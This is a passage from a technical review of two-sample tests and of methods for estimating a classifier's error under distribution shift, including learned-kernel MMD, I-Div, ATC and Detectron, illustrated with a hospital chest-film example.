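Accuracy counts a confident answer the same as a near guess, so it discards information. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) instead uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with a kernel learned by a neural network. The network turns each example into a list of features, and the kernel compares these lists. Training maximises the squared MMD divided by its estimated standard deviation, a ratio that largely determines the test's power in large samples.

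Liu and colleagues train the kernel on one part of the data and run a permutation test on the other. If they used the same data for both, they would have to retrain the network for every permutation. Training a classifier fixes exactly what the test will compare, whereas training the kernel fixes only the features, and the test then uses the held-out examples to find where the two samples differ in those features.

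This makes better use of the held-out data. Across four datasets, the average power was 55% for classifier accuracy, 66% for the difference between the classifier's mean scores, and 76% for the learned kernel. When comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-10.1, using 1,000 images from each set for training and 1,031 for testing, the learned kernel detected the difference in 74.4% of trials and classifier accuracy in 45.2%.

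The advantage disappears on small samples. On the HIGGS particle data with a sample size of 1,000, the learned kernel had a power of 11.3%, not far above the 5% false alarm rate, while a plain Gaussian kernel with only its width fitted to the data had a power of 13.2%. The learned kernel's power rose to 40.3% with 3,000 examples and 100% with 10,000.

Liu and colleagues also derive how to divide N examples between training and testing if training finds the best kernel. The number used for training should grow roughly as N to the power ¾, so a small sample needs a larger share for training, even though it has few examples to spare for testing.

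Hospitals often have data on far more past patients than new ones. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) extends the learned-kernel test to samples of unequal size and finds that the test has higher power when it uses all the available examples than when the larger sample is cut to match the smaller one.

### Tests that use the whole sample

For data with a fixed number of categories, theory puts a figure on the cost of a split. Harsha, Ravi and Koch (2026), in *Second-Order Asymptotics of Two-Sample Tests*, study tests that compare the category frequencies in two full samples of n examples each. To a first approximation, the chance of a miss falls as

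$$e^{-2nB},\qquad B=-\ln\sum_z\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)},$$

and no valid test can make it fall at a faster exponential rate. Grootveld, Chen and Gandikota (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Tests for One- and Two-Sample Problems*, prove the same optimality for a test based on relative entropy. A test that scores only a held-out half has n/2 examples from each site, which halves the exponent. If the best test on the full data misses a shift once in 10,000 times, the best test on half the data misses it about once in 100. But this theory does not help with photographs, where nearly every image is its own category.

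*Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (English, Fukumizu and Suzuki, 2026) proposes a test that requires no training. It pairs every old example with every new one and forms noisy blends of each pair, some closer to the old example and others closer to the new one by the same amount. If p = q, the two kinds of blend have the same distribution. The statistic is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them. The test computes this statistic at several noise levels, ranks each value among those from the shuffles, and combines the ranks.

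They measured power on Blob, an artificial dataset of nine clusters whose shapes differ between the samples. The table gives the results for 270 examples per sample. The MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE tests compute MMD with many kernels on the full sample and combine the results.

| Test | Examples per sample for fitting or selection | Examples per sample for testing | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel, width from a rule of thumb | none set aside | 270 | 7.0% |
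| Gaussian kernel, width chosen on half the data | 135 | 135 | 39.4% |
| Gaussian kernel, width chosen on extra data | 270 extra | 270 | 84.5% |
| Random forest classifier | 135 | 135 | 34.3% |
| MMD-FUSE | none set aside | 270 | 76.3% |
| MMDAgg | none set aside | 270 | 76.7% |
| English and colleagues' test | none set aside | 270 | 93.4% |

The extra data behind the 84.5% doubles the total, so that figure is not the power the split test would have if it didn't need to split its data. Among tests with 270 examples per sample, the one that combines many kernels had nearly twice the power of the split kernel test. The rule of thumb also avoids a split but had a power of only 7%, so avoiding a split is not enough by itself. With 90 examples per sample, no test without extra data had a power above 15%, and the random forest's was 5.8%, about the false alarm rate.

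None of the tests here that avoid a split learns features from the data. That suits Blob, where a test mostly needs a suitable kernel width. On harder images, learning features may help enough to justify a smaller test sample. *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (2026) reports a power close to 100% on CIFAR-10.1, higher than both the learned-kernel test and the two tests that combine many kernels. *DUAL* (2025) learns several different kernels at once but still splits the data, which leaves a smaller sample for the test.

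### Refitting on every random split

Harel, Crammer and colleagues (2014), in *Concept Drift Detection Through Resampling*, test for shift in a stream of labelled examples. They use the loss of the task model itself, so a change that does not affect its predictions causes no alarm. Their test has four steps:

1. Fit a model on the older examples and compute its loss on the newest block.
2. Pool all the examples and split them at random into two parts of the same sizes as before.
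3. Fit a new model on the first part and compute its loss on the second. Repeat this for many random splits.
4. Raise an alarm if the loss on the time-ordered split is higher than nearly all the losses on the random splits.

Every model in this comparison is fitted to the same number of examples and scored on unseen ones, so overfitting affects the ordered split and the random splits equally. If the distribution has not changed, the ordered split behaves like another random split. When the examples are independent and the test has no tolerance for small changes, the comparison is an ordinary permutation test with an exact limit on the false alarm rate.

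In the cell model with 50 cells, 100 patients per site and s² = 4, comparing the training loss with the loss on new patients gave an expected gap of 4 without any shift. In the resampling test, the expected loss without a shift is 6 for the ordered split and for every random split, so the expected gap is zero. With a shift of d = 2, the ordered loss averages 10. The losses on random splits also rise, because the pooled data now contain both kinds of patient, and they average 8 if each split keeps two patients per cell on each side.

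Harel and colleagues tried the test on 18,846 newsgroup posts, with a simulated user who liked some subjects and disliked others. After every 1,000 posts, a third of the preferences changed. The test found 95% of the changes, and 92% of its alarms were correct. The best of three earlier methods found 70% of the changes, and 25% of its alarms were correct. Retraining after each alarm gave an error rate of 19%, the same as retraining at the true change points. A model that never discarded old posts had an error rate of 38%.

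The test needs labels for the newest block and hundreds of model fits; this experiment used 500 random splits per check. It is also one-sided, so it gives no alarm if the new data are easier to predict. And an alarm does not mean that a new model would do better. In one of Harel and colleagues' experiments, the drift was a rise in the share of wrong labels from 5% to 30%. Such noise raises the loss of every reasonable model, and discarding the older, cleaner data would make the next model worse.

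### A procedure for 100 labelled patients from each hospital

When labels are scarce, the resampling test has an advantage over a split because it uses every old patient to fit the model and every new patient to score it. Refitting is practical if the model is small, such as a logistic regression. The following procedure is reasonable for 100 labelled patients from each hospital.

1. **Use an existing model if there is one.** If it was trained on other patients, score all 200 patients with it and shuffle the hospital names among the losses. Nothing needs fitting or holding out.
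2. **Otherwise, fit on the old hospital.** Fit the model on its 100 patients and compute the average loss on the 100 new ones.
3. **Permute whole patients and refit.** Divide the 200 patients at random into two groups of 100, fit on one group and score on the other. Repeat this 999 times, including any tuning, and count the real split as one of the 1,000 when computing the p-value.
4. **Hold out patients to measure the size of the shift.** Divide the old patients into five folds and fit five models, each on four folds. Subtract their average loss on the held-out old patients from their average loss on the new patients. This estimates, without bias, how much worse a model fitted to 80 old patients does at the new hospital.
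5. **Run a control with no shift.** Divide the old hospital's patients at random into two groups of 50 and treat one group as the new hospital. Run steps 2 and 3 with 99 random splits, and repeat the control 200 times with fresh groups. A correct program should raise about 10 alarms at the 5% level, and usually between 4 and 16. Many more would point to an error in the program, such as a model that carries over from one split to the next.

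If the model is too large to refit hundreds of times, the analyst can fit it once on 50 of the old patients, compute losses on the other 50 and all 100 new patients, and shuffle only the hospital names on those 150 losses. The new patients don't need to be split, since none of them were used to fit the model.

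## Estimating the change in risk when deployment data have no labels

The procedure that uses 100 patients from each hospital requires a diagnosis for every new patient. Without those diagnoses, a hospital can still test whether the films have changed, but it can estimate the model's risk at the new site only if it assumes something about how the labels relate to the films. Importance Divergence (I-Div) estimates this risk from labelled training data, and other methods use the model's confidence.

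### The same films with different diagnoses

Suppose every film is either clear or cloudy, and the model diagnoses pneumonia whenever the film is cloudy. The old hospital has 800 labelled patients who were not used for fitting:

| | Cloudy film | Clear film | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Healthy | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 160 | 640 | 800 |

The model is wrong about the 70 healthy patients with cloudy films and the 10 pneumonia patients with clear films, so its error rate is 10%.

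The new hospital sends 800 films without diagnoses, and 160 of them are cloudy, as before. If its doctors apply the same criteria, the error rate is still 10%. If they attribute every cloudy film to some other disease, the model is wrong on all 160 cloudy films and 10 clear ones, and the error rate is 21%. If every diagnosis is the opposite of the model's, the error rate is 100%. The unlabelled films are identical in all three cases, so any method that uses only the old data and the new films must give the same estimate for each, no matter how many unlabelled films the hospital sends.

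Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier at the new site can be determined only if the assumptions about the shift leave only one possible distribution of labels for each input. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best predictor for the new site.

### Importance weighting under covariate shift

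The usual assumption is covariate shift, in which the distribution of labels for a given input stays the same. The labelled old patients can then represent the new ones, provided that each counts in proportion to how common such patients are at the new site:

$$\epsilon_q(h)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim p}\bigl[w(x)\,\ell(h(x),y)\bigr],\qquad w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

The weight w is called the density ratio. Suppose 60% of the new hospital's films are cloudy, compared with 20% at the old one. Each patient from the old hospital with a cloudy film then gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each with a clear film gets 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The 80 errors have a total weight of 70 × 3 + 10 × 0.5 = 215 out of 800, so the estimated error rate at the new hospital is 26.9%.

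The same films could also come from label shift. If 62.5% of the new patients have pneumonia and the disease looks the same as before, 60% of the films are again cloudy. The model still misdiagnoses 10% of the sick patients and 10% of the healthy ones, so its error rate is 10%. Garg and colleagues use a similar example to show that no single method can be right under both assumptions. The hospital has to know something about the cause of the change, such as whether it has admitted a larger share of sick patients.

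Weighting also requires the old data to contain every kind of input that occurs at the new site. Suppose 40% of the new films are clear, 50% are cloudy and 10% are blurred in a way that never occurred before. The clear and cloudy films contribute 22.5 percentage points to the error rate. The old data give no information about errors on the blurred films, so the total could be anything from 22.5% to 32.5%. A program that rescales the weights to add up to one would report 25%, with no warning that the blurred films were left out.

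A few large weights can make the estimate unstable even when the old data cover every kind of input, as *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) points out. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw². With weights of 3 and 0.5, this is 400, so the 800 patients provide about as much precision as 400 unweighted ones. *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* (2011) describes a remedy by Shimodaira, who raised the weights to a power below one when training models. Taking square roots here would increase the effective sample size to about 666 but lower the estimated error rate from 26.9% to 17.6%.

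In practice, the weights have to be estimated, typically with a domain classifier. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of old and new films and gives a film a 75% chance of being new, that film's estimated weight is 0.75/0.25 = 3. In *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift*, Meghrazi and Li (2026) show that the accuracy of an estimated error rate depends only on the share of the total weight that falls on the model's mistakes. In one of their experiments, calibrating the domain classifier made the weights more accurate on average but the estimated error rate less accurate.

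Ratios are easier to estimate from a few model outputs than from whole images, but using outputs introduces another bias. A network may stay confident on corrupted images it gets wrong. Weighting by its outputs then matches those images to clean ones with the same confidence, on which the network was usually right. Meghrazi and Li use the term "reliability shift" for this change in the error rate at fixed outputs.

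If the labelling rule may also have changed, the weights must depend on the label as well. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) estimates such weights, but its method needs a small labelled sample from the new distribution.

### How I-Div is calculated

I-Div, which Zhao, Cao and colleagues proposed in 2024, combines importance weighting with a neural network that estimates the density ratio. It has five steps:

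1. Take as the target the absolute gap between the trained model's risks on p and q.
2. Replace the gap with an upper bound that can be written as an average over p.
3. Learn the density ratio r(x) from the trained model's own features.
4. Choose a likelihood ratio v to represent the change in the labels.
5. Average the result over labelled training examples.

The target in step 1 is the absolute value of the risk gap G. Step 2 uses the fact that the absolute value of an average is never more than the average of the absolute values:

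$$\lvert\epsilon_p(h)-\epsilon_q(h)\rvert\;\le\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim p}\Bigl[\bigl\lvert r(x)\,v(x,y)-1\bigr\rvert\,\ell(h(x),y)\Bigr].$$

Here r is the density ratio written as w above, and v is the ratio of label probabilities, q(y|x)/p(y|x). Under covariate shift, v is 1.

The bound can be positive even when the risk has not changed. If the model had a 10% error rate on both cloudy and clear films, its risk would stay at 10% when the share of cloudy films rose from 20% to 60%, but the bound would be 8 percentage points. When the loss is the same for every input, the bound equals that loss times the L1 distance between the input distributions, the distance that Mohri and Muñoz Medina rejected.

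#### The density ratio

The network for step 3 takes the features that the trained model computes just before its final layer and passes them through a small trainable component with a positive output. It minimises the average of

$$c\log r(x)+\lambda\bigl(r(x)^{c}-1\bigr)^2$$

over both samples, where c is 1 for a training example and −1 for a deployment example. The logarithm pushes the ratio down on training examples and up on deployment examples.

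This objective does not recover the true density ratio. Zhao, Cao and colleagues start from a problem that the true ratio solves, with a constraint on averages of r and 1/r over whole distributions. But they then replace the constraint with the squared term, which penalises every example whose ratio differs from 1. With λ = 1, the default in their experiments, setting the derivative to zero gives a minimiser of 1.33 where the true ratio is 3 and 0.84 where it is 0.5, even with unlimited data. Their convergence theorem covers only the distance between the learned ratio and this minimiser, so it does not account for the error above.

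#### The likelihood ratio

Nobody can estimate the true v without deployment labels, as Zhao, Cao and colleagues acknowledge. They instead choose the v that makes an error bound small, so that the estimate converges quickly. It minimises the training-sample average of

$$v+\frac{\gamma}{2}(rv-1)^2,$$

subject to the average of rv being 1. Fast convergence is no evidence that the estimate converges to the right value. The squared term also penalises the difference between rv and 1, which is exactly what I-Div averages to measure the shift.

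The minimisation problem has an exact solution, if v may take any value:

$$r(x)v(x)-1=\frac1\gamma\Bigl(\hat{\mathbb E}\Bigl[\frac1r\Bigr]-\frac1{r(x)}\Bigr).$$

The size of the estimate is therefore inversely proportional to γ, which the user chooses. The solution also depends only on the inputs, so it contains no information about how the labels have changed.

For very large γ, the product rv becomes 1 in the exact solution, and the estimate is then zero for any shift. Zhao, Cao and colleagues state instead that v itself becomes 1, which would be the covariate-shift assumption. Their paper gives an approximate formula for v rather than the exact solution, and this formula contains the factor γr(x) − 1. With γ = 1, the factor is positive for examples with r above 1 and negative for those with r below 1, so one of the two groups gets a negative v, which is impossible for a ratio of probabilities.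 Their published code would show whether the experiments used this formula.

#### The average over training samples

Step 5 multiplies each training example's loss by the size of rv − 1 and takes the average. If the model interpolates these examples, every loss is zero, so I-Div is zero no matter how different the two distributions are. Held-out labelled data from the old site would avoid this problem, but Zhao, Cao and colleagues draw their labelled samples from the model's training dataset and do not describe a held-out split.

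The table shows the calculation for the 800 patients when the share of cloudy films rises from 20% to 60%. The calculation assumes covariate shift and unlimited data for learning the ratio, and it uses the exact solution for v.

| Quantity | Value in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Actual rise in the error rate | 16.9 |
| Upper bound with the true density ratio and v = 1 | 18.1 |
| The same with the learned density ratio, λ = 1 | 3.1 |
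| The same with the chosen v, γ = 1 | 3.2 |
| The same with γ = 10 | 0.3 |
| Any of these estimates if the model interpolates the samples | 0 |

### Experiments with I-Div

The experiments use the same design as the comparison with R-divergence, with shifted and matching pairs of 1,000-image samples. The AUROC scores would be the same if every estimate were five times too small.

I-Div easily detects foreign classes. Zhao, Cao and colleagues trained models on nine of the ten CIFAR10 classes and used the remaining class as test data, and did the same with the ten digits in SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The AUROC was 100% for all 20 classes. They then trained a ResNet18 on all of CIFAR10 and compared the training images with other datasets:

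| Test data | Accuracy | AUROC of R-divergence | AUROC of I-Div |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images | 0.0% | 100 | 100 |
| SVHN | 17.0% | 100 | 100 |
| Caltech256, photographs of 256 kinds of object | 2.4% | 100 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-100, photographs of 100 other classes | 2.2% | 100 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-10.1, new photographs of the same ten classes | 73.4% | 100 | 43.4 |
| STL-10, photographs of mostly the same classes | 63.0% | 100 | 37.2 |

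They consider the low values for CIFAR-10.1 and STL-10 a success because the model is still useful on these images. Distinguishing usable from unusable data is a reasonable goal, but I-Div is meant to estimate the change in risk. An accuracy of 63% is a large drop for a ResNet18, which usually classifies more than 90% of ordinary CIFAR10 test images correctly.

The value of 37.2 is below 50, so I-Div usually estimated a larger difference between two samples of CIFAR10 training images than between CIFAR10 and STL-10.

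The same problem appears with Office-Home, a collection of images of everyday objects in four visual styles. Models trained on one style and tested on the other three were between 48.5% and 76.1% accurate, while the AUROC of I-Div stayed between 44.8 and 51.4. I-Div barely responded even for the model that was wrong on more than half of the new images.

I-Div did better when Zhao, Cao and colleagues added four kinds of noise to CIFAR10. As they raised the noise rate from 0.1 to 0.9, accuracy fell and I-Div's AUROC rose. The order of I-Div's results matched the harm to the model, unlike R-divergence's scores, which were uniformly high.

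I-Div's performance depends heavily on the choice of network. With VGG19, an older design, the AUROC was only 73.0 for random images, 74.5 for SVHN and 66.0 for CIFAR-100, although VGG19's accuracy on these images was as poor as ResNet18's. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 83.3 with MobileNet and 89.5 with EfficientNet. Zhao, Cao and colleagues nevertheless describe I-Div's performance as robust and consistent across designs. One possible explanation is that VGG19 fitted its training images more closely, which would leave I-Div with smaller losses to average. The paper does not report the training losses needed to test this.

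### Adversarial images

An adversarial image contains a small change calculated to make a model fail. Zhao, Cao and colleagues made such images from CIFAR10 with perturbations of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.3. The network's accuracy collapsed as the perturbations grew, but the AUROC of I-Div stayed low. The density ratio by itself separated the original and adversarial images well at every perturbation size, so the features contained evidence of the change, but combining the ratio with v and the training losses removed that evidence.

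They defend this result by pointing out that people cannot see the difference between the two sets of images. They argue that a measure that agrees with human perception should therefore give a low discrepancy, and that engineers should respond to the low value by making the network more robust instead of rejecting the images.

This defence is inconsistent with the definition of I-Div, which is meant to estimate how much one particular trained network's risk differs between two distributions. That difference grew sharply. Whether a better network could handle the images is a separate question. It resembles asking whether the best crop has changed, which the Jensen form of H-divergence addresses. A hospital that used I-Div to decide whether its current model was safe would be reassured just as the model was failing. The appeal to perception is also doubtful for the largest perturbation, because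 a change of 0.3 is plainly visible if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

### Predicting accuracy from confidence

A hospital can use the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its predicted class, instead of estimating a density ratio. If the model is calibrated, it is right on 80% of the images where its confidence is 80%, so its average confidence on the new images predicts its accuracy on them. In the example with 800 patients, a calibrated model has a confidence of 56.25% on cloudy films and 98.4% on clear ones. When 60% of the films are cloudy, its average confidence is 73.1%, which predicts the same 26.9% error rate as importance weighting. Both predictions are wrong in the same way if the cause is label shift.

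Neural networks are often overconfident, and a correction fitted on old data may not hold on new data. Garg and colleagues therefore proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which uses only a confidence threshold. If the model misclassifies 10% of held-out old images, ATC sets the threshold so that 10% of those images fall below it. If 25% of the new images fall below the same threshold, ATC estimates an error rate of 25%.

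In the original tests, ATC was usually the most accurate of the methods compared. On natural shifts of CIFAR-10, its estimates were off by about 3 percentage points on average, compared with 6.9 for average confidence and 5.7 for importance weighting. It did worse when familiar classes included new kinds of object, such as new breeds of an animal, and its average error then ranged from about 7 to 20 points.

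ATC can be wrong even under covariate shift, where the labelling rule stays the same. In a simplified model, Garg and colleagues show that it overestimates accuracy if the new inputs come from a narrower range. Meghrazi and Li found that ATC was more accurate than their own weighted estimate on CIFAR-10.1, but ATC has no comparable guarantee.

ATC did less well in a recent retest. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods in 18 settings, using networks saved at different stages of training. The paper also introduced FRAP, which combines the model's predictions with those of CLIP and then applies a threshold as ATC does. CLIP is a model trained on a large and varied collection of images and captions. COTT, another method in the comparison, uses optimal transport. The table shows the average difference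 between the estimated and true error rates, in percentage points.

| Method | CIFAR-10, natural shift | MNIST | Average of 18 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 11.55 | 6.86 | 13.76 |
| Average confidence | 11.54 | 1.97 | 12.30 |
| ATC | 12.00 | 10.27 | 8.45 |
| COTT | 11.96 | 13.81 | 6.72 |
| FRAP with CLIP | 2.14 | 12.42 | 6.53 |

ATC still beat average confidence overall, but its error on CIFAR-10 was four times as high as in the original study, and on MNIST it was far worse than average confidence. Mixing early and late stages of training may explain part of the difference. FRAP's small lead over COTT depends on the outside model, since replacing CLIP with a similar model raised FRAP's average error to 7.32. I-Div is not among the methods compared, although Zhilin Zhao is both the first author of the I-Div paper and the corresponding author of this study.

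ATC can be more accurate if it allows for differences between classes. A model trained on many examples of one disease and few of another tends to be overconfident about the common disease and underconfident about the rare one, so a single threshold suits neither. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate threshold for each predicted class. Across 197 shifts in three classification tasks, this reduced the average error from 4.38 to 3.50 points. Also recalibrating the confidences for each class reduced it to 2.93 points.

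Labelling a few new patients can give a better estimate than any of these methods. If a hospital diagnoses n randomly chosen new patients, their observed error rate differs from the true rate by at most about 40/√n percentage points on average. That limit is 8.3 points for 23 patients, slightly better than ATC's average in the retest, and 6.5 points for 38 patients, about the same as FRAP's. Matching the 2.93 points would take about 186 patients. The estimate from labelled patients also remains valid if the diagnostic criteria have changed, as long as the labels follow the new criteria.

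## Disagreement between models as a sign of harmful shift

If a tenth of a new hospital's films are blurred in a way that never occurred in the training data, importance weighting leaves them out without warning. One way to detect the problem is to look for a second model that does as well as the deployed one on the old films but diagnoses the new ones differently. One model could label every blurred film healthy and another could label them all pneumonia, yet both could fit the training data equally well. The training data therefore give no basis for trusting the deployed model's diagnoses of blurred films.

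Ginsberg and colleagues based a test called Detectron on this idea. They call a covariate shift harmful if at least two models that do well on p are more likely to disagree with each other on q than on p. This definition requires no labels from q. It also does not require the deployed model to be wrong, since a model can be right about an input that other good models get wrong.

### How Detectron trains models to disagree

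Detectron starts with the deployed classifier f, its labelled training data and an unlabelled deployment sample Q.

1. Record f's prediction for every example in Q.
2. Copy f and continue training the copy, g. On the training data, g learns the true labels with the usual cross-entropy loss. On Q, it learns to contradict f.
3. Stop early if g's accuracy on held-out data from p falls by more than 5%.
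4. Remove the examples on which g now contradicts f, and train another copy on the rest of Q. Repeat this for up to five models.
5. Compute the disagreement rate, which is the share of Q that at least one of the models contradicts.

The loss in step 2 is the disagreement cross-entropy. With N classes, and $g_c(x)$ for the probability that g gives to class c, it is

$$\tilde\ell(x)=-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{c\ne f(x)}\log g_c(x).$$

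It is lowest when g assigns zero probability to the class f predicts and spreads the probability evenly over the other classes. With two classes, minimizing it is the same as training g to predict the class f did not predict.

Each deployment example has a weight of 1/(|Q| + 1), where |Q| is the size of the deployment sample. Ginsberg and colleagues justify this weight with a counting argument. Suppose g's score is 1 point for each training example it classifies correctly plus 1/(|Q| + 1) for each example in Q on which it contradicts f. Contradicting f on all of Q adds |Q|/(|Q| + 1), which is less than 1, so misclassifying a training example in order to contradict f more often always lowers the score.

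The argument is correct when counting points, but not for cross-entropy. Suppose there are two classes and 20 deployment films, and f is 99.9% confident about each film. Lowering g's probability for f's answer to 50% on all 20 reduces the weighted loss by 5.9. Pushing a training example just over the decision boundary adds about 0.7 to the loss, so g could misclassify eight training examples and still lower the total loss. The early stopping in step 3 therefore matters more than the counting argument suggests.

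### The theorem and its threshold

Suppose f and g are fixed, and a tester counts their disagreements on n fresh examples from p and n from q. If p = q, either count is equally likely to be the larger. The probability that q's count is larger is therefore half the probability that the counts differ. Ties are rarest when the models disagree on half of all inputs, which gives the limit in Ginsberg and colleagues' theorem:

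$$p^\star=\frac12\left(1-4^{-n}\binom{2n}{n}\right).$$

The limit is about 0.41 for n = 10 and 0.46 for n = 50. If the probability of a larger count on q exceeds it, p and q must differ. The limit applies to that probability, not to a single observed sample. With ten examples from each side, q's count can be larger up to about 41% of the time without any shift.

A test based on the theorem needs deployment examples that g has not seen, so the tester would have to split Q. Ginsberg and colleagues reject this because they want to detect a shift from as few as ten examples. Suppose g disagrees with f on 20% of inputs from p, and the tester splits ten deployment films evenly. An alarm at the 5% level then requires disagreement on four of the five held-out films, whereas with ten held-out films it would require only five of the ten. The split also leaves only five films from which g can learn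 to disagree.

### Matched overfitting

Detectron instead trains its models on all of Q and counts disagreements on the same examples. The resulting rate overestimates disagreement on fresh data, because a flexible network can memorise individual films and disagree with f on them even if they are ordinary.

To allow for this, Detectron repeats the whole procedure on 100 samples of the same size from p, using examples that f was not trained on. It raises an alarm if the disagreement rate on Q is above the 95th percentile of these 100 rates. Memorising raises the rate on both kinds of sample, so a higher rate on Q suggests that f's predictions are easier to contradict there.

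Detectron matches the amount of overfitting in the comparison samples to that in the sample being tested, instead of holding out data to remove overfitting from the disagreement rate. H-divergence similarly fits its three models to equally many examples. In Detectron, the sample size, number of models and length of training must be the same for the tested sample and the comparison samples. The comparison can require up to 500 extra models, but a hospital can train them before deployment if it knows how large its samples will be.

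The comparison samples also need to be independent, which is difficult with little data. In the heart disease experiment below, only 119 patients from p remained after training and validation. Two random samples of 50 from this group share 21 patients on average, so their rates vary less than those of independent samples. For a statistic that behaves like a simple average, the real false alarm rate would be about 15% instead of 5%.

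### Detection rates with 10, 20 and 50 examples

Ginsberg and colleagues tested Detectron on three shifts that reduce performance. Accuracy fell from 87% on CIFAR-10 to 77% on CIFAR-10.1, and from 93% to 81% when a classifier of Camelyon17 tissue slides was applied to slides from another hospital. On heart disease records from other countries, the AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.70. The table shows the percentage of deployment samples on which each test raised an alarm, using 100 samples each of 10, 20 and 50 data points.

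| Test | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-divergence | 2 / 5 / 4 | 3 / 7 / 23 | 15 / 26 / 37 |
| Domain classifier | 3 / 4 / 4 | 11 / 59 / 59 | 15 / 51 / 98 |
| Learned kernel | 24 / 10 / 5 | 42 / 62 / 69 | 9 / 12 / 27 |
| Ordinary ensemble, disagreement | 23 / 40 / 74 | 10 / 11 / 13 | 2 / 0 / 32 |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37 / 54 / 83 | 97 / 100 / 96 | 24 / 57 / 82 |
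| Detectron, entropy | 35 / 56 / 92 | 97 / 100 / 100 | 45 / 88 / 100 |

The entropy version averages the class probabilities of f and the disagreeing models and tests whether these averages are more uncertain on Q than on familiar data.

The ordinary ensemble consists of networks trained from different random seeds but not trained to disagree. Its low detection rates on Camelyon17 show how much the disagreement training contributes there. On the heart disease data, the domain classifier overtook Detectron's disagreement version when the sample size reached 50 patients.

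This was also an independent test of H-divergence, which did badly. On CIFAR-10.1 it raised no more alarms than a test at the 5% level would raise without a shift. Ginsberg and colleagues used the original code and the min form, and fitted variational autoencoders to the inputs. After talking to the inventors of H-divergence, they also tried training the autoencoder on the old data first, but power on small samples stayed low. They attribute the low power to the noise of fitting such models to so little data, which agrees with Zhao and Cao's criticism. However, the comparison is uneven because Detectron uses the deployed classifier and the training labels, while the autoencoders only learn to reconstruct the inputs. Earlier tests of H-divergence used at least 200 examples.

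An outside test of Detectron gave much worse results. Saragih, Cao and Balaji (2025), in *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold*, ran it with a small convolutional network to compare it with their own method. With the standard weight, the disagreement version detected no shifts on CIFAR-10.1 with 10, 20 or 50 examples. On Camelyon17 it detected 10% of the shifts with 20 examples and none with 10 or 50. The entropy version detected 40% to 60% of the shifts on CIFAR-10.1 and none on Camelyon17.

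Saragih and colleagues conclude that the results depend heavily on the network, and note that theirs was only about 63% accurate on CIFAR-10. Low accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, because networks of the same design were about 91% accurate on Camelyon17. The experiments also used only ten random seeds, too few to place a 5% threshold precisely. With 50 Camelyon17 examples, the disagreement rate had an AUROC of 0.795, so it contained some information about the shift even though no sample passed the threshold.

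### From an alarm to a bound on the error

Disagreement can also give an upper limit on the deployed model's error rate. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, define the disagreement discrepancy of two classifiers as

$$\Delta(h,h')=\epsilon_q(h,h')-\epsilon_p(h,h'),$$

where $\epsilon_q(h,h')$ is the share of inputs from q on which h and h' give different answers. Mansour and colleagues' discrepancy searches over all pairs of models for the largest such gap. Here h is always the deployed model, and only its opponent h', called the critic, varies.

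If y* is the true labelling rule and applies to both distributions, then by definition

$$\epsilon_q(h)=\epsilon_p(h)+\Delta(h,y^*).$$

Nobody can compute the last term without deployment labels. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train a critic to agree with h on p and disagree with it on q, and assume that its discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true rule. With $n_p$ examples from p and $n_q$ from q that the critic has not seen, the following bound then holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

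$$\epsilon_q(h)\le\hat\epsilon_{\hat p}(h)+\hat\Delta(h,h')+\sqrt{\frac{(n_p+4n_q)\ln(1/\delta)}{2n_pn_q}}.$$

They defend the assumption by arguing that the critic is trained specifically to make h look bad, while the true labels are not chosen that way. But they also show that, apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself. A hospital without labels therefore cannot check the assumption separately from the bound, and has to rely on how often the bound held in earlier cases.

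The last term adds at least 18 percentage points when δ = 1% and the deployment sample has 68 images, as some of their samples do.

The experiments covered 11 image datasets. The critic was a linear classifier that used either the network's internal features or its logits (raw class scores). The table gives the results for networks that were not trained to make the two distributions look alike.

| Method | Average distance from the true error rate | Cases where the true error rate did not exceed the estimate |
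|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% |
| ATC | 6.7 points | 30% |
| Critic on features | 28.1 points | 100% |
| Critic on logits | 15.0 points | 99% |
| Critic on logits, without the last term | 8.3 points | 76% |

ATC, the confidence threshold method, was the most accurate of these but was too optimistic in 70% of cases. The critic's bound almost always held, but it was much further from the true value.

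Rosenfeld and Garg predicted one kind of failure. Domain-adversarial training forces a network to compute features that can't be used to tell p from q. A critic with discrepancy Δ would tell them apart with accuracy (1 + Δ)/2 if the two were equally common, so this training also keeps Δ small, however large the real error is. For such networks, the bound from logits held in only 75% of cases.

### More of the inputs that the model gets wrong

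In the earlier film example, the model diagnoses pneumonia from every cloudy film. Under covariate shift, its error rate rises from 10% to 26.9% when the share of cloudy films rises from 20% to 60%. The critic with the largest discrepancy disagrees with the model only on cloudy films, so Δ = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. With unlimited data, the bound is therefore 50%, which is correct but nearly twice the true error rate.

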